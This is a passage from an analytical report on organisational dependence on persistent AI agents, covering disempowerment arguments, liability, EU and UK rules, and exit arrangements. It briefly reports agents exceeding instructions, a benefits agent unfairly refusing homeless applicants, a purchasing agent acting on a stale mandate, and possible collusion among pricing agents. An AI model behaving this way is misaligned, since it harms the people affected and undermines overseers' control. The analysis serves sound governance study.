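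## Is depending on agents different from depending on electricity, software or key staff?

Most organisations already depend on things they could not easily do without. A hospital needs electricity, a shop needs its bank's payment system, and a small firm may need the one accountant who understands its books. Hardly anyone considers this dependence a reason to give them up, so the purchasing company's dependence on its agent may be no more worrying.

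### The case that nothing is new

Specialisation makes people more productive by making them depend on one another. A surgeon who also had to generate the hospital's power would perform fewer operations. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) argues that institutions should preserve certain human abilities. But it also argues that requiring every patient or worker to be able to do unaided what an AI system does for them would misunderstand how modern specialisation works.

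An agent can be safer to depend on than an employee. A purchasing employee, for example, could resign with a month's notice and take most of what she knows to a competitor. If the software allows it, the company can copy an agent's notes every night and restart the agent from them after a failure.

Societies have also developed safeguards for older kinds of dependence. Hospitals keep generators, banks reconcile their accounts with one another, and professional bodies license doctors and lawyers. On this view, agents lack such safeguards mainly because they are new.

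### Offices that outlast their purpose

Persistence is not new either. In the early twentieth century, the sociologist Max Weber considered a fully established bureaucracy one of the hardest social structures to destroy. Its trained officials each do a specialised part of the work and are hard to replace, so chaos follows if they stop working. In the part of his essay reprinted in *Classical Sociological Theory and Foundations of American Sociology*, Weber observes that an office tends to continue after its task is done and to pass to a new holder. The office runs on written files and general rules, much as the supplier agent runs on its notes and its mandate.

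Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) examined the common opinion that government agencies hardly ever die, and found that only about 15% of the US federal agencies that existed in 1923 had disappeared by 1973. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, pointed out that Kaufman's sample left out every agency both created and closed between those years. Lewis found that 251 of the 426 agencies created after 1946 had disappeared by 1997, which is 59%, though his article gives the share as 62%. A change of party in Congress or the White House was one of the main causes. *Political Learning from Rare Events* (2004) found that the risk of closure peaked about five years after an agency started work.

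But closing an agency rarely ends its work. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission, it created a new board to carry out the remaining functions. The government set up the Federal Energy Administration to deal with the 1973 oil embargo and meant it to last a couple of years, but the agency outlasted the embargo by adopting the broader goal of energy independence. Washington Monthly's *Why the Sun Will Never Set on the Federal Empire* complained about the agency in 1976. Congress closed it the following year but moved its work to the new Department of Energy.

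Lewis's figures therefore weaken the claim that organisations are immortal, but not the claim that their tasks are. They also show how governments close an office while keeping its work going. When the National Biological Service lost its independence in 1995, most of its staff moved to the US Geological Survey along with its functions, so the people who knew the work went with it. The purchasing company could move its supplier reviews to another agent, but the knowledge would follow only if the company could also move the old agent's state.

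### Discretion

Unlike electricity, an agent with a standing mandate makes decisions. A power cut can delay a supplier's review, but the agent can give the supplier a worse rating.

Employees and contractors also have discretion, and usually more of it than agents do. A council that pays an outside firm to assess benefit claims has delegated far more serious decisions than any that the supplier agent makes. Discretion therefore distinguishes an agent from electricity and most cloud software, but not from an outsourcing firm or a key employee.

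A narrower difference is that employees decide individually whether to refuse an order. One might refuse because of her conscience, her professional licence or a fear of prosecution, while a colleague might decide differently. Models also refuse requests, as Claude did with some from the US government. But a model's refusals depend heavily on how its developer trained it, so one company can influence what agents refuse to do for thousands of customers.

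Organisations may also lack suitable controls for software that has discretion. *Reckoning with AI Agents*, by Simon, Ross Arguedas and Eggert, summarises a 2025 symposium at Oxford where some participants argued that firms' existing controls often assume that a person makes the final decision and that the firm can reproduce any result on demand. An agent that acts alone and gives slightly different answers each time fits neither assumption. These were participants' opinions, not research findings. A firm could also write new controls.

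### One update in many institutions

Suppose a hundred companies each employ a buyer, and every year each buyer has a 1% chance of starting to reject suppliers over trivial flaws in their paperwork. If the buyers act independently, about one company a year will develop the problem. Now suppose the companies instead use agents that all run on the same model, and each year there is a 1% chance that an update makes the model behave this way. The average is still one company a year, but in 99 years out of 100 no company has the problem, and in the remaining year all of them do. A supplier that could survive losing one customer might not survive losing all of them at once.

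Simon and colleagues report that participants at the Oxford symposium warned that many firms rely on a few model providers, whose shared blind spots could cause correlated failures. Some also feared that price-setting agents at different banks might collude without being told to, which would hurt customers even though every agent was working normally. But speakers also said that a large British bank might use about 150 models. That variety could limit the effect of one bad update, unless many of the models come from the same few providers.

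Shared software already creates the same risk. Microsoft's faulty upgrade in November 2026 disrupted courts and councils in many countries on the same day. People can also share a mistake if they trained at the same schools or follow the same professional standard, though mistakes usually spread more slowly among people.

Agents also make different institutions' judgements correlated, which is harder to notice than a correlated outage. If an update made purchasing agents slightly stricter about certificates, each company would see only that it had approved slightly fewer suppliers than usual. Persistence might reduce this effect a little, because two agents with different notes may treat the same supplier differently even after the same update. An outsourcing firm could cause a similar shift by changing its assessors' instructions, but it would affect only its own clients, and the assessors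 would know about the change.

### A worker that belongs to someone else

The company that provides an agent can change how it works or withdraw it. This is true of any rented service, including cloud software, as Railway's customers learned when Google suspended Railway's account. An outsourcing firm can also assign different staff to a contract or give notice.

Agents differ more sharply from a company's own employees. By updating the model, an outside firm could largely replace the supplier agent's judgement overnight while the agent appears the same. The buyer can resign, but no outside firm can change her judgement in this way.

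When an outsourcing contract ends, the client can try to hire the people who did the work. In Britain, employment law often transfers them automatically to whoever takes it over. A company has no similar option when its supplier retires a model. The supplier has this control because of how companies buy agents, and some companies could avoid it by running an open-weight model, which they can download and keep.

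### When the people who could object are gone

A buyer who reviews suppliers herself can object to a rating, delay it or quietly warn the supplier. Once an agent does the whole review, nobody at the company may know enough to object. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that each decision to delegate can be reasonable, even though together they weaken the institutions people use to challenge decisions.

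*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) presents this as a causal chain. An institution begins to treat human deliberation as slow and expensive, so it delegates more. People then lose the ability to do the work, so they cannot contest the results, and the loss of control becomes irreversible. The early steps resemble what happened at the purchasing company. The last steps are much less certain, because the evidence that people lose skills is mixed and institutions have reversed course before, as the Pentagon did when it removed Claude.

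Robodebt is the best evidence that ordinary software, and not just agents, can remove the people who might object. Its fixed rules calculated debts that staff had once checked by hand, and the department kept its compliance phone number off the letters. Outsourcing moves the people who might object to another firm, where a contract may discourage them from speaking up, but they can still notice an unfair result.

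AI could also make it easier to challenge decisions. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* notes that AI can explain expert language and generate counterarguments, so supplier C might use its own agent to dispute a rating. That would help only if someone at the purchasing company had the time and authority to change the rating. The paper also warns that AI may strengthen the people who write its instructions and approve exceptions, while weakening those who receive the finished service.

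| | Electricity | Cloud software | Outsourcing firm | Key employee | Persistent agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has discretion | No | Rarely | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can change in many institutions at once | It can fail, but its function stays the same | Yes | Among its own clients | No | Yes, if they share a model |
| Another company can alter or withdraw it | It can cut off supply, usually under regulation | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, unless the customer runs the model itself |
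| Removes people who could object | Rarely | Sometimes | It moves them elsewhere | No | Often |

### The argument of *Gradual Disempowerment*

A company has a problem if it loses the people who could object to its decisions. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) ask in *Gradual Disempowerment* what would happen if a whole society lost such people. Their argument is about AI in general, so it applies to persistent agents but doesn't depend on them.

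"Gradual Disempowerment", a paper by Kulveit and colleagues, begins with the claim that governments and markets serve people fairly well, though nothing guarantees that they will. People influence these systems deliberately by voting or by choosing what to buy. The systems also need people, which the paper suggests may matter more. A government that needs skilled workers, taxpayers and soldiers has a reason to educate them and give them political rights. Even a dictator needs guards who will follow orders. In the United States, workers' pay has stayed at around 60% of economic output for more than a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of output, so the economy is mostly people producing things for other people.

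Institutions will need people less if AI systems can do the same work more cheaply. A firm that keeps people in its decisions out of caution may lose business to one that doesn't, and states face similar pressure from rival states. Taxes on AI profits could replace taxes on wages. Police officers and soldiers can refuse to act against a crowd, but a government with enough automated weapons and surveillance would no longer need their agreement.

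Automation can weaken the checks that one part of society places on another. Companies that profit from it can spend the money lobbying for laws that allow more of it. Attempts to protect people can also shift the problem elsewhere. If the state supports displaced workers with regular payments, they gain an income but come to depend on a state that has less need of them.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest that people might remain comfortable and keep voting while their votes mattered less and less. In the extreme case, people could not get enough land, energy or food to live. Either outcome could come about as each firm and government responds to its own incentives, even if no AI system seeks power.

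The main historical comparison is with rentier states, which live largely on income such as oil revenue. These states tend to answer less to their citizens because they need less from them. Norway is an apparent exception, having stayed a democracy after decades of oil wealth. But it was a democracy before it found oil, and it still needs its citizens' work and taxes, so its example doesn't show what happens when a state needs neither.

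Pensioners are a better counterexample. They supply little labour and no soldiers, yet governments in many democracies hesitate to cut their pensions because they vote in large numbers. This suggests that voting gives people influence that doesn't depend on their labour or military service. A defender of the argument could reply that pensioners are protected partly by workers who expect to retire one day, and that this protection would weaken if hardly anyone worked, though no country has yet tested this.

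### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that people would stay passive long enough. He argues that *Gradual Disempowerment* includes only feedback that makes matters worse and omits the conflict that new technology usually provokes. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike partly to limit the use of AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the machine breakers were.

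He also objects to the assumption that AI will spread in much the same way everywhere. The European Union has stronger labour protection than the United States, and China's government keeps tighter control over how companies deploy AI. He therefore expects countries to follow different paths, some of which may reverse.

Kulveit and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism. They accept that people could try to limit AI, but expect countries that did so to fall behind the others, and think AI surveillance could help governments suppress protest. Jedlička's examples are also mixed, since he concedes that early machine-breaking often had only a short-lived effect. He also thinks people whose jobs depend on AI could plausibly form a political bloc to defend it. Users mobilised to keep a system on a small scale when they persuaded OpenAI to restore GPT-4o. Resistance to AI makes a smooth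 slide less likely, but people could also resist attempts to limit it.

*How to Count AIs* argues that the remedies for disempowerment will be political, because people will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. That will be enough only if governments still have to obey voters whose work they no longer need.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), a mathematical treatment of cooperation between people and AI, argues that institutions can protect a weaker party by making the stronger one lose more from conflict than it gains. If breaking a law would cost an AI-run firm $10 million in penalties and lost trade, the firm has no financial reason to break it for a gain of $5 million, but it does for a gain of $50 million. The protection therefore lasts only if penalties keep pace with what AI can produce. Laws that still bound AI after people had lost their leverage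 would continue to protect them, but that protection would depend entirely on whoever enforced the laws. The paper is more hopeful about the case where human productivity rises as fast as AI's capability. In its calculations, cooperation can then last even if AI's goals don't perfectly match people's.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that dependence does not necessarily lead to a loss of control. It uses the term "permanent disempowerment" only for cases in which people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to regain it. The purchasing company is far from permanently disempowered in this sense, since it can still hire a buyer.

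*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, suggests that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with agents working alone. The people in those teams may mostly go along with the AI, as the manager already does when approving supplier C's lower rating without reading it. If they do, and the teams still win on speed and cost, important work could drift away from what people value while humans remain officially in charge.

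### Differences of kind and of degree

For a single organisation, these are mostly differences of degree, though the combination is newer than any one of them. Outsourcing firms have discretion, and cloud software can change everywhere overnight. An agent can do both and also remove the people who would notice, while outsourcing firms and cloud software don't usually combine all three. An organisation therefore has good reason to prepare more carefully than it would for an ordinary software contract, though the preparations themselves may be familiar.

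Depending on agents would differ in kind from depending on electricity, software or key staff only at the scale that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes. Electricity, software and outsourcing changed which workers institutions needed, but institutions still needed large numbers of them. If AI ended that need, people would lose a source of influence that no earlier technology had removed. The paper's critics give good reasons to doubt that this would happen smoothly or everywhere, but not to doubt that being needed as workers gives people influence.

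The organisation and the people it serves can also be harmed separately. If the purchasing company lost its agent, it might suffer for months while its suppliers sold their parts to someone else. A council might be able to drop its benefits agent with almost no disruption, and so not depend on it, even though the agent had wrongly refused a hundred families the year before.

Exit cost measures dependence only from the organisation's side. A high exit cost gives the company a reason to tolerate its agent's errors, but the calculation includes only errors that harm the company, so it puts no limit on errors that harm only other people. Supplier C may be able to find another customer after an unfair rating, but a family whose benefit claim the council wrongly refuses can't apply to another council. The family needs someone with the power to overturn the decision, whether or not the council could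 easily replace the agent.

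## Who is responsible, and what do existing rules require?

Someone harmed by an agent's decision needs to know who has to put it right, which may be unclear if the person who instructed the agent left long ago. Suppose the purchasing manager wrote the agent's mandate in December 2024 and told it to accept late safety certificates from supplier D while D moved factories. She left a year later, and the operations director became the agent's owner but never read the old instructions. In December 2026 the agent orders brackets from D, whose certificate has lapsed. A bracket breaks and injures a customer's technician.

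The technician would probably claim first against D, which made the bracket. But the agent should not have ordered from D, so he might also have a claim against the people and companies behind the agent.

### Who answers for an inherited mandate?

The former manager has the weakest connection to the injury. Her instruction was reasonable while D was moving, and she couldn't change it after she left. In most legal systems an employer is also liable for harm its staff carelessly cause at work, so the technician would have little reason to sue her personally. Her position would be worse if she knew the instruction would stay in force after the move and told nobody.

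The operations director could have changed the instruction. If she had accepted the role, could see the agent's stored rules and never checked them, the company could fairly hold her accountable as an employee. If the company had only entered her name in a form when the manager left, whoever ran the handover would bear most of the fault. Whether she personally owes the technician anything is a separate question, and courts are often reluctant to make people pay strangers for something they failed to do.

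The company's directors would struggle to argue that nobody could have predicted the agent's behaviour. Blycha and colleagues point out that courts generally ask whether a kind of harm was foreseeable, not whether anyone foresaw exactly how it would happen. Because agents have already exceeded their instructions in published incidents, they conclude that a responsible director could not authorise an agent unless its authority was limited and could be revoked. They are proposing a system that would provide both safeguards, so they have an interest in this conclusion, and most of the cases they cite do not involve AI. But their reasoning applies well here, because anyone could foresee that a temporary instruction would go out of date.

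The company is the easiest party to hold responsible. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), an airline's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying his ticket. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, but a Canadian tribunal rejected this. The tribunal hears small claims and its decisions don't bind other courts, but California's legislators have taken the same view. Since January 2026, the state's AB 316 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The company could still argue that somebody else was also at fault.

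The company would also have trouble disowning the order. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which automated programs can form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed their actions. The Act does not make instructions expire with age, so an order placed under a two-year-old instruction can bind the company just as one placed under a new instruction would.

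The AI supplier's responsibility is the least settled. The agent did what the company told it to do. The technician's lawyers might argue that software is defective if it follows a temporary instruction for two years without checking whether it still applies. The supplier would reply that the company could have set an expiry date.

In the EU, the AI supplier's liability may depend on when it sold the agent. The revised Product Liability Directive, which member states had until 9 December 2026 to adopt, treats software as a product and lets injured people claim without proving carelessness. It covers only products that reach the market after that date, so an agent sold in 2024 would probably fall under the older rules unless the AI supplier had since modified it substantially. Under the directive, courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after its sale, though it is unclear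 whether storing an instruction counts as learning. The directive protects only individuals, so if the agent had instead dropped supplier C because of an outdated instruction, C couldn't use it to recover lost sales.

American courts haven't settled how far an AI supplier is responsible for what customers do with its system. In *Mobley v Workday* (2024), a federal court let a job applicant pursue his claim that a company selling screening software had acted as the employers' agent, but didn't decide whether the company was liable. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging that it had endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without enough safeguards. That case concerns a developer's own conduct, so even a win for the state might not settle who is responsible when an agent acts on a customer's old instruction.

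It is also unsettled whether a company that uses an agent should be liable even if everyone took proper care. Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability could discourage firms from using agents if they have no practical way to manage or insure the risk. Without strict liability, the technician might recover nothing from anyone but D.

### What the EU AI Act will require

The EU's AI Act would hardly affect the order to D. Most of its duties apply only to high-risk systems, which are either part of products covered by EU safety law or intended for use in one of eight listed areas. These areas include education, employment, essential services, law enforcement and justice, but not buying parts such as brackets. A council's benefits agent would normally count as high-risk. Robodebt might not have counted, because it followed fixed rules and the Act covers only systems that infer how to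 produce their outputs.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that EU member states approved in June 2026, postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for products.

When the rules for high-risk systems take effect, the company that provides such a system will have to design it so that staff can oversee it effectively, which includes understanding its limits, overriding its output and stopping it safely. The organisation that uses the system will have to assign oversight to people with enough training and authority, monitor the system as the provider's instructions require, and suspend it if it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. It will also have to keep the system's logs for at least six months. If it keeps them only for that minimum,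 they will not show where a two-year-old instruction came from.

Gardhouse and colleagues see a gap between these two sets of duties: the provider must build in oversight measures or specify them for its customer, but the Act, in their reading, doesn't clearly require the customer to carry them out. This reading is open to dispute, because customers must follow the provider's instructions for use, which could include those measures. The Act also relies on staff being able to halt a system in a safe state, but an agent that has already sent money or made promises may not have one, even if the customer follows the instructions exactly.

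A persistent agent can also move into a high-risk use without anyone buying new software. For example, the personnel department might add a sentence to the purchasing agent's mandate telling it to rank applicants for the vacant buyer's job. Recruitment is one of the listed high-risk uses. If the new task changes the agent's intended purpose, the company legally becomes its provider and takes on the heavier duties. Under the Omnibus, the original provider must then supply technical documents and access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that customers should not adapt the agent for high-risk use.

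The European Commission's May 2026 draft guidelines would make it harder for AI suppliers to avoid these duties. A general-purpose system would count as high-risk unless its provider consistently excluded high-risk uses in the instructions, the contract and all other material, so a single disclaimer would not be enough. Clearer guidance is needed. In a 2023 study that Gardhouse and colleagues cite, experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI by risk.

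### Reports on a system that keeps changing

Even a correctly classified agent may stop matching its provider's description. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act treats an AI system as a finished product with a fairly stable level of risk. Providers assess most of that risk before they sell the system and can generally meet their later duties with periodic reports. But an agent's risks also depend on the tools and permissions it receives and on what it learns from its work.

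Suppose the council assesses its benefits agent in January and finds no unfair treatment. In March a caseworker asks one applicant with no fixed address for two extra documents. The agent stores this as a rule for everyone without a fixed address, and by June it is refusing far more homeless people. The provider has changed nothing, so its technical file is still accurate. The council must update its own assessment when circumstances change, but this change is visible only in the agent's stored rules.

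An incident report might not identify the cause either. Providers must report serious incidents once they can establish a causal link to their system, which is difficult when the model, the council's instructions and another firm's database all contributed. The database supplier may have no duties under the Act beyond what its contract requires. Gardhouse and colleagues propose giving regulators ongoing information about how agents behave in use. As a first step, one central body would collect the information that companies already have to report.

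The Act is somewhat less static than this criticism suggests. It requires providers to manage risk throughout a system's life, and lets authorities inspect premises, demand documents and in some cases examine source code. The criticism is also a prediction, because the high-risk duties haven't started. But the council would learn of the rule on homeless applicants long before any regulator did, and only by looking for it.

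Continuous monitoring would also require staff that regulators don't have. The EU's AI Office employed 125 people in late 2025, 15 short of its target, and some of them worked on promoting AI rather than regulating it. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models proposed having 200 people implement the AI Act, half of them in the safety unit. METR has about 30 people working almost entirely on the risks of agents built on the most advanced models. Pay makes recruitment harder. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, senior technical staff earn between $52,000 and $109,000 at the AI Office and between $126,000 and $175,000 at Britain's AI Security Institute.

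National authorities will supervise most high-risk systems, and many were still deciding how many staff they needed. The AI Office would supervise the council's agent if the same company had built both the agent and its model. If another company had built the agent on that model, a national authority would generally supervise it.

### Rules on losing a supplier

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, already requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to plan for losing a supplier. A firm that relies on a supplier's digital service for a critical or important function must have an exit strategy for it. The firm has to identify an alternative supplier or a way to bring the work back in-house, and test its plan for making the switch without disrupting its business.

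DORA also requires the supplier's contract to cover termination, business continuity and the return of data in a usable form, according to Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA*. If a bank used a persistent agent to investigate disputed payments, these terms should help it recover the agent's notes. But another agent might not be able to use the notes, and they might not show why the first agent treated certain customers as trustworthy. The duty to have an exit strategy would not apply if the bank used the agent only for a minor task, such as buying office chairs.

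Supervisors have good reason to worry about suppliers. EU financial firms reported 3,383 major technology incidents in 2025, according to Mondaq's *ESAs Publish First Annual Report On Major ICT-related Incidents Under DORA*. About 29% of them, or roughly 980, began with failures at outside providers. Two-thirds of the 3,383 incidents caused little or no disruption, but the figures don't show how firms would cope with losing a supplier permanently. The European Central Bank's supervisory priorities for 2027–29 include a review of cloud services and of whether banks could maintain or restore critical functions after losing a supplier, according to Libnanews' *Banks*.

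Britain has a similar regime for suppliers whose failure could disrupt many financial firms at once. The Treasury designates them as critical third parties, and three financial regulators then oversee the services that matter to the whole sector. HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* explains that the regulators can collect information and enforce rules on resilience. Financial firms remain responsible for managing the risks from their suppliers.

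Neither regime has yet designated a company whose main business is developing AI models. Britain made its first four designations in July 2026: Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. It added five more firms on 17 November, including BlackRock and Bloomberg (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). The EU had designated 19 providers by July, according to National Law Review's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System*. They include the European arms of Microsoft, Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

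Some of the designated companies sell AI through their cloud services, but British oversight covers only the services that regulators consider systemic, and the Treasury hasn't listed AI models or agents among them in its announcements. DORA affects AI suppliers mainly through their contracts with financial firms. In July 2026 the EU's three financial supervisors told firms how to manage the risks of the most advanced models, but placed no new legal duties on the companies that make them.

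Pressure to designate AI companies may grow. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) takes its figure from a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. The figure covers AI from outside suppliers in general, so it doesn't show how many firms use persistent agents. Parliament's Treasury Committee has said the government may need to consider designating specific AI firms, according to Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime*.

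Designation can make a supplier less likely to fail, but a bank would still need trained staff to take over if the supplier raised its prices or withdrew a model. It could even encourage banks to rely more on a supplier that now seemed safe.

The European Banking Authority's guidelines come closer to addressing the loss of skill. They require banks to avoid becoming "empty shells" that have outsourced so much that little of substance remains. A new version, published in September 2026, keeps this requirement and the duty to have exit strategies for critical functions, according to Mondaq's *Beyond Outsourcing*. But it covers only non-digital services, and Legal 500's *Beyond Outsourcing* (2026) reported in late November that it had no start date yet. Once it applies, a bank will have to follow it when handing its complaints desk to another firm's staff, but will generally have to look to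 DORA instead if it gives the desk to an AI agent.

Outside finance, the EU's Data Act gives customers of cloud services a right to switch providers and take their data with them. This would help the purchasing company move to a rival agent if its current one counts as a cloud service. The Act doesn't require the company to have anyone who could do the work by hand.

### Guidance and pledges

Official guidance on agents goes further than the law in some respects, but nobody has to follow it. In January 2026 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a framework for organisations that use AI agents. It advises them to limit an agent's access and autonomy before they deploy it, allocate responsibility to named people, and decide when a person must approve an action. An organisation that followed it would have decided who was responsible for the agent's orders before anyone was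 hurt. The framework also recommends training to help staff keep basic skills as agents take over tasks.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework recommends procedures for retiring AI systems safely, contingency plans for failures in high-risk AI from outside suppliers, and clear responsibility for switching off systems that do not behave as intended. It predates most persistent agents, but much of its advice would still help a company that buys one. NIST began separate work on standards for agents in February 2026.

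When Gardhouse and colleagues were writing, 24 AI developers had also signed the EU's code of practice, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while Meta had refused. Signing is voluntary, but the duties behind the code are law, and following it helps a company show that it complies. The code requires developers to assess loss of control over AI as a risk, but gives little detail on how anyone should oversee or stop an agent. California and New York have passed laws on the safety of advanced AI, but these apply to large developers and don't regulate how a company hands work to an agent.

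| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What it requires or recommends about stopping |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | People must be able to override and halt the system |
| DORA | Binding on EU financial firms | Tested exit plans for critical functions |
| UK critical third parties regime | Binding on nine suppliers | Suppliers must be able to withstand and recover from disruption |
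| European Banking Authority guidelines, 2026 version | Supervisory guidance, no start date yet | Exit strategies for critical functions that depend on non-digital services |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Little on stopping agents |
| Singapore's framework for agents | Voluntary guidance | Limits on agents, and training so that staff keep basic skills |
| NIST's framework | Voluntary guidance | Safe retirement and contingency plans |

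### Safe to use, but hard to stop using

Most of these rules concern whether a system is safe to use, and few concern whether the organisation could manage without it. Binding requirements for an exit plan apply mainly to finance.

From December 2027, the council will need trained staff who can override its benefits agent and suspend it if it endangers people's rights. The AI Act doesn't require the council to show that it could decide next month's claims without the agent. If the council had let its caseworkers go, suspending the agent would leave families without money, so the person with authority to suspend it might let it keep running even after she had found the rule about homeless applicants. A bank that relied on an agent for a critical function would already need a tested plan for continuing that function without the agent.

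## Which arrangements keep an exit open, and what do they cost?

Outside finance, few rules require an organisation to be able to manage without its agent, so a company that buys one would have to arrange this itself. It could set end dates for the agent's mandate, choose a successor for the agent's owner, and keep the records in a form that another system can read. It could also sign up a second supplier, rehearse a stoppage and keep trained staff in reserve. Setting dates and choosing a successor takes a few days a year, while keeping staff in reserve means paying their salaries.

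### Mandates that end unless someone renews them

An expiring mandate ends an agent's permission on a set date unless someone with the authority to grant it renews it. If the instruction to accept supplier D's late certificates had expired in May, when D finished its move, the agent would not have ordered from D in November without a valid certificate.

Microsoft's identity system applies this idea to an agent's access to other systems. According to Microsoft's *Manage agent identities in your organization*, the person accountable for an agent receives a notice before its access expires, and extending that access requires a new approval. But the instructions in the agent's notes don't expire with its access. The agent could lose access to the supplier mailbox and still have the instruction about D in its notes.

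Microsoft is also testing a policy that requires people to reconfirm agents periodically, according to Entradiff's *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, which tracks changes to the company's documentation. Another trial policy sends a warning after an agent has been inactive for 60 days, disables it after 90 and deletes it after 455. This would remove idle agents, but not a purchasing agent that still sends reminders every weekday on a departed manager's instructions.

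Renewal takes little time if the agent has few rules. Reviewing 40 rules every quarter, at five minutes each, would take the manager a little over three hours. Forgetting to renew could be far more disruptive, since purchasing might stop while she was on holiday. The company could limit the damage by warning her and a colleague two weeks before the mandate lapses, and by letting the agent keep reading records and preparing drafts afterward.

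She will probably soon click "renew" 40 times without reading anything, given how rarely users of Anthropic's programming tool refuse its permission requests. But even a careless renewal needs someone who still works there, so a mandate would expire if its owner had left. The company could also show her what each rule had led to since the last renewal, such as "six orders accepted without a valid certificate". Anthropic's users rejected plans far more often than single actions, so she might look harder at a rule's consequences than at its wording, though this still needs testing on real renewals.

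### OpenClaw's inferred commitments

The manager can put an end date on a mandate only if she knows the mandate exists. For part of 2026, OpenClaw had an optional feature that created small tasks the user hadn't requested. OpenClaw's *Inferred commitments* explains that after replying, the software could search the recent conversation in the background for something to follow up on. If a user mentioned having a job interview the next day, the agent might ask afterwards how it had gone.

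The feature only sent check-in messages. It was off by default and sent at most three a day unless the user changed the limit. The agent had no access to tools when it sent them, so it couldn't have placed an order. Users could also list and dismiss the stored commitments.

OpenClaw removed the feature in version 2026.8.1. Users who want a follow-up must now create a scheduled job and choose its timing and instructions. The documentation doesn't give a reason, so the removal may not have been a safety measure. The change makes the agent's authority easier to see, because each follow-up now comes from a job that somebody deliberately created. An administrator revoking the purchasing agent could find "chase supplier D on Monday" in the list of jobs and delete it.

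The inferred commitments were short-lived, but a recurring job runs until someone removes it, so a visible mandate still needs an end date. The update also deleted the stored commitments, and users who were counting on one had to recreate it themselves.

### A successor for the owner

Microsoft requires each agent identity to have at least one sponsor, a person who answers for the agent. Microsoft uses "owner" for the technical administrator. If the sponsor leaves the company, the system passes the role to the sponsor's manager.

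This keeps the name up to date, but the new sponsor may not know about the role. Microsoft says administrators can set up automatic emails to managers and co-sponsors, and its *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* warns that without such a process, the agents transfer silently. The operations director could become responsible for the purchasing agent this way without ever reading the instruction about D.

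A proper handover would take longer. The director could spend a week answering the agent's questions while the purchasing manager was still there to help, then go through the agent's rules and outstanding commitments with her. If that took each of them three working days, it would still be much less work than reconstructing the reasons for the ratings later. The company could also make every mandate expire 30 days after a change of owner unless the director renewed it. Microsoft's documents describe what the software can do, but there is little evidence yet on how well people take over agents in practice.

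### Records that another system can read

Portable records make rebuilding easier. OpenClaw's standing orders are text files, so a user can copy them to another program. The purchasing company would also need the agent's outstanding promises, the sources of its rules and a list of its permissions. It could test the export by giving it to a new buyer or a rival agent and asking why supplier B kept its rating and what the original agent had promised D. The export would fail the test if neither could answer, even if every file opened correctly.

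A new model might also behave differently with the same records. How much that matters depends on whether the old agent behaved well because of its model or because of the rules around it. *Where Reliability Lives* (Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden, 2026) tested this in a simulated mining settlement, where five software characters had standing duties such as drawing water and hauling ore. A separate program checked each action they attempted against the state of the simulated world, entered valid actions in a permanent ledger, and refused the rest with a reason.

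The researchers kept these rules fixed while they interfered with the characters. They disabled parts of the characters' memory, stopped them in the middle of tasks and replaced them with a language model. In the final experiment, they brought back the original characters and told them something false. Five properties held in every run:

- The settlement had one accepted history.
- The program gave a reason for every refusal.
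- Duties could be recovered from the ledger.
- The program never accepted the same work twice.
- It never accepted a false claim that a duty was complete.

The language model had no memory of its own, but when the researchers stopped and restarted it, it recovered its duties from the ledger in all three runs.

The quality of the work changed a lot. In quiet weeks, the original characters completed 16 to 18 valid actions per run and the language model completed 321 to 429. When someone else had reserved an item, the characters tried to take it about 41 times per run, while the model stopped after one to three attempts. In another test, the researchers told the characters about a load of ore that didn't exist. Those that trusted the source made roughly 900 attempts per run to act on the claim. The program refused them all, but the characters went on believing the claim all week.

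The purchasing company could therefore keep its spending limits, its check for duplicate orders and its list of promises in software outside the model. It would then have a good chance of keeping those protections when it changed models. It shouldn't expect the new model to be as tactful with suppliers or as quick to notice an odd delivery figure.

The surrounding rules can also cause the errors. In a part of the study that used no language model, Marsden and colleagues changed one rule about how the settlement recorded evidence, and false findings in sabotage cases fell from 44 to 4 out of 107. If the purchasing company's ratings are unfair because of how it records late deliveries, a new model may produce the same unfair ratings.

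The study covered one simulated world and one substitute model, with three runs per condition in the tests on the characters. The researchers had designed the rules to guarantee the five properties, and no character had a reason to look for a way around the rules. All 2,581 of the language model's claims to have completed a duty were true, so the study did not test the check against false claims. The study is good evidence that a company can separate some protections from the model, but not that those protections would stop a capable agent trying to evade them.

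### A second supplier

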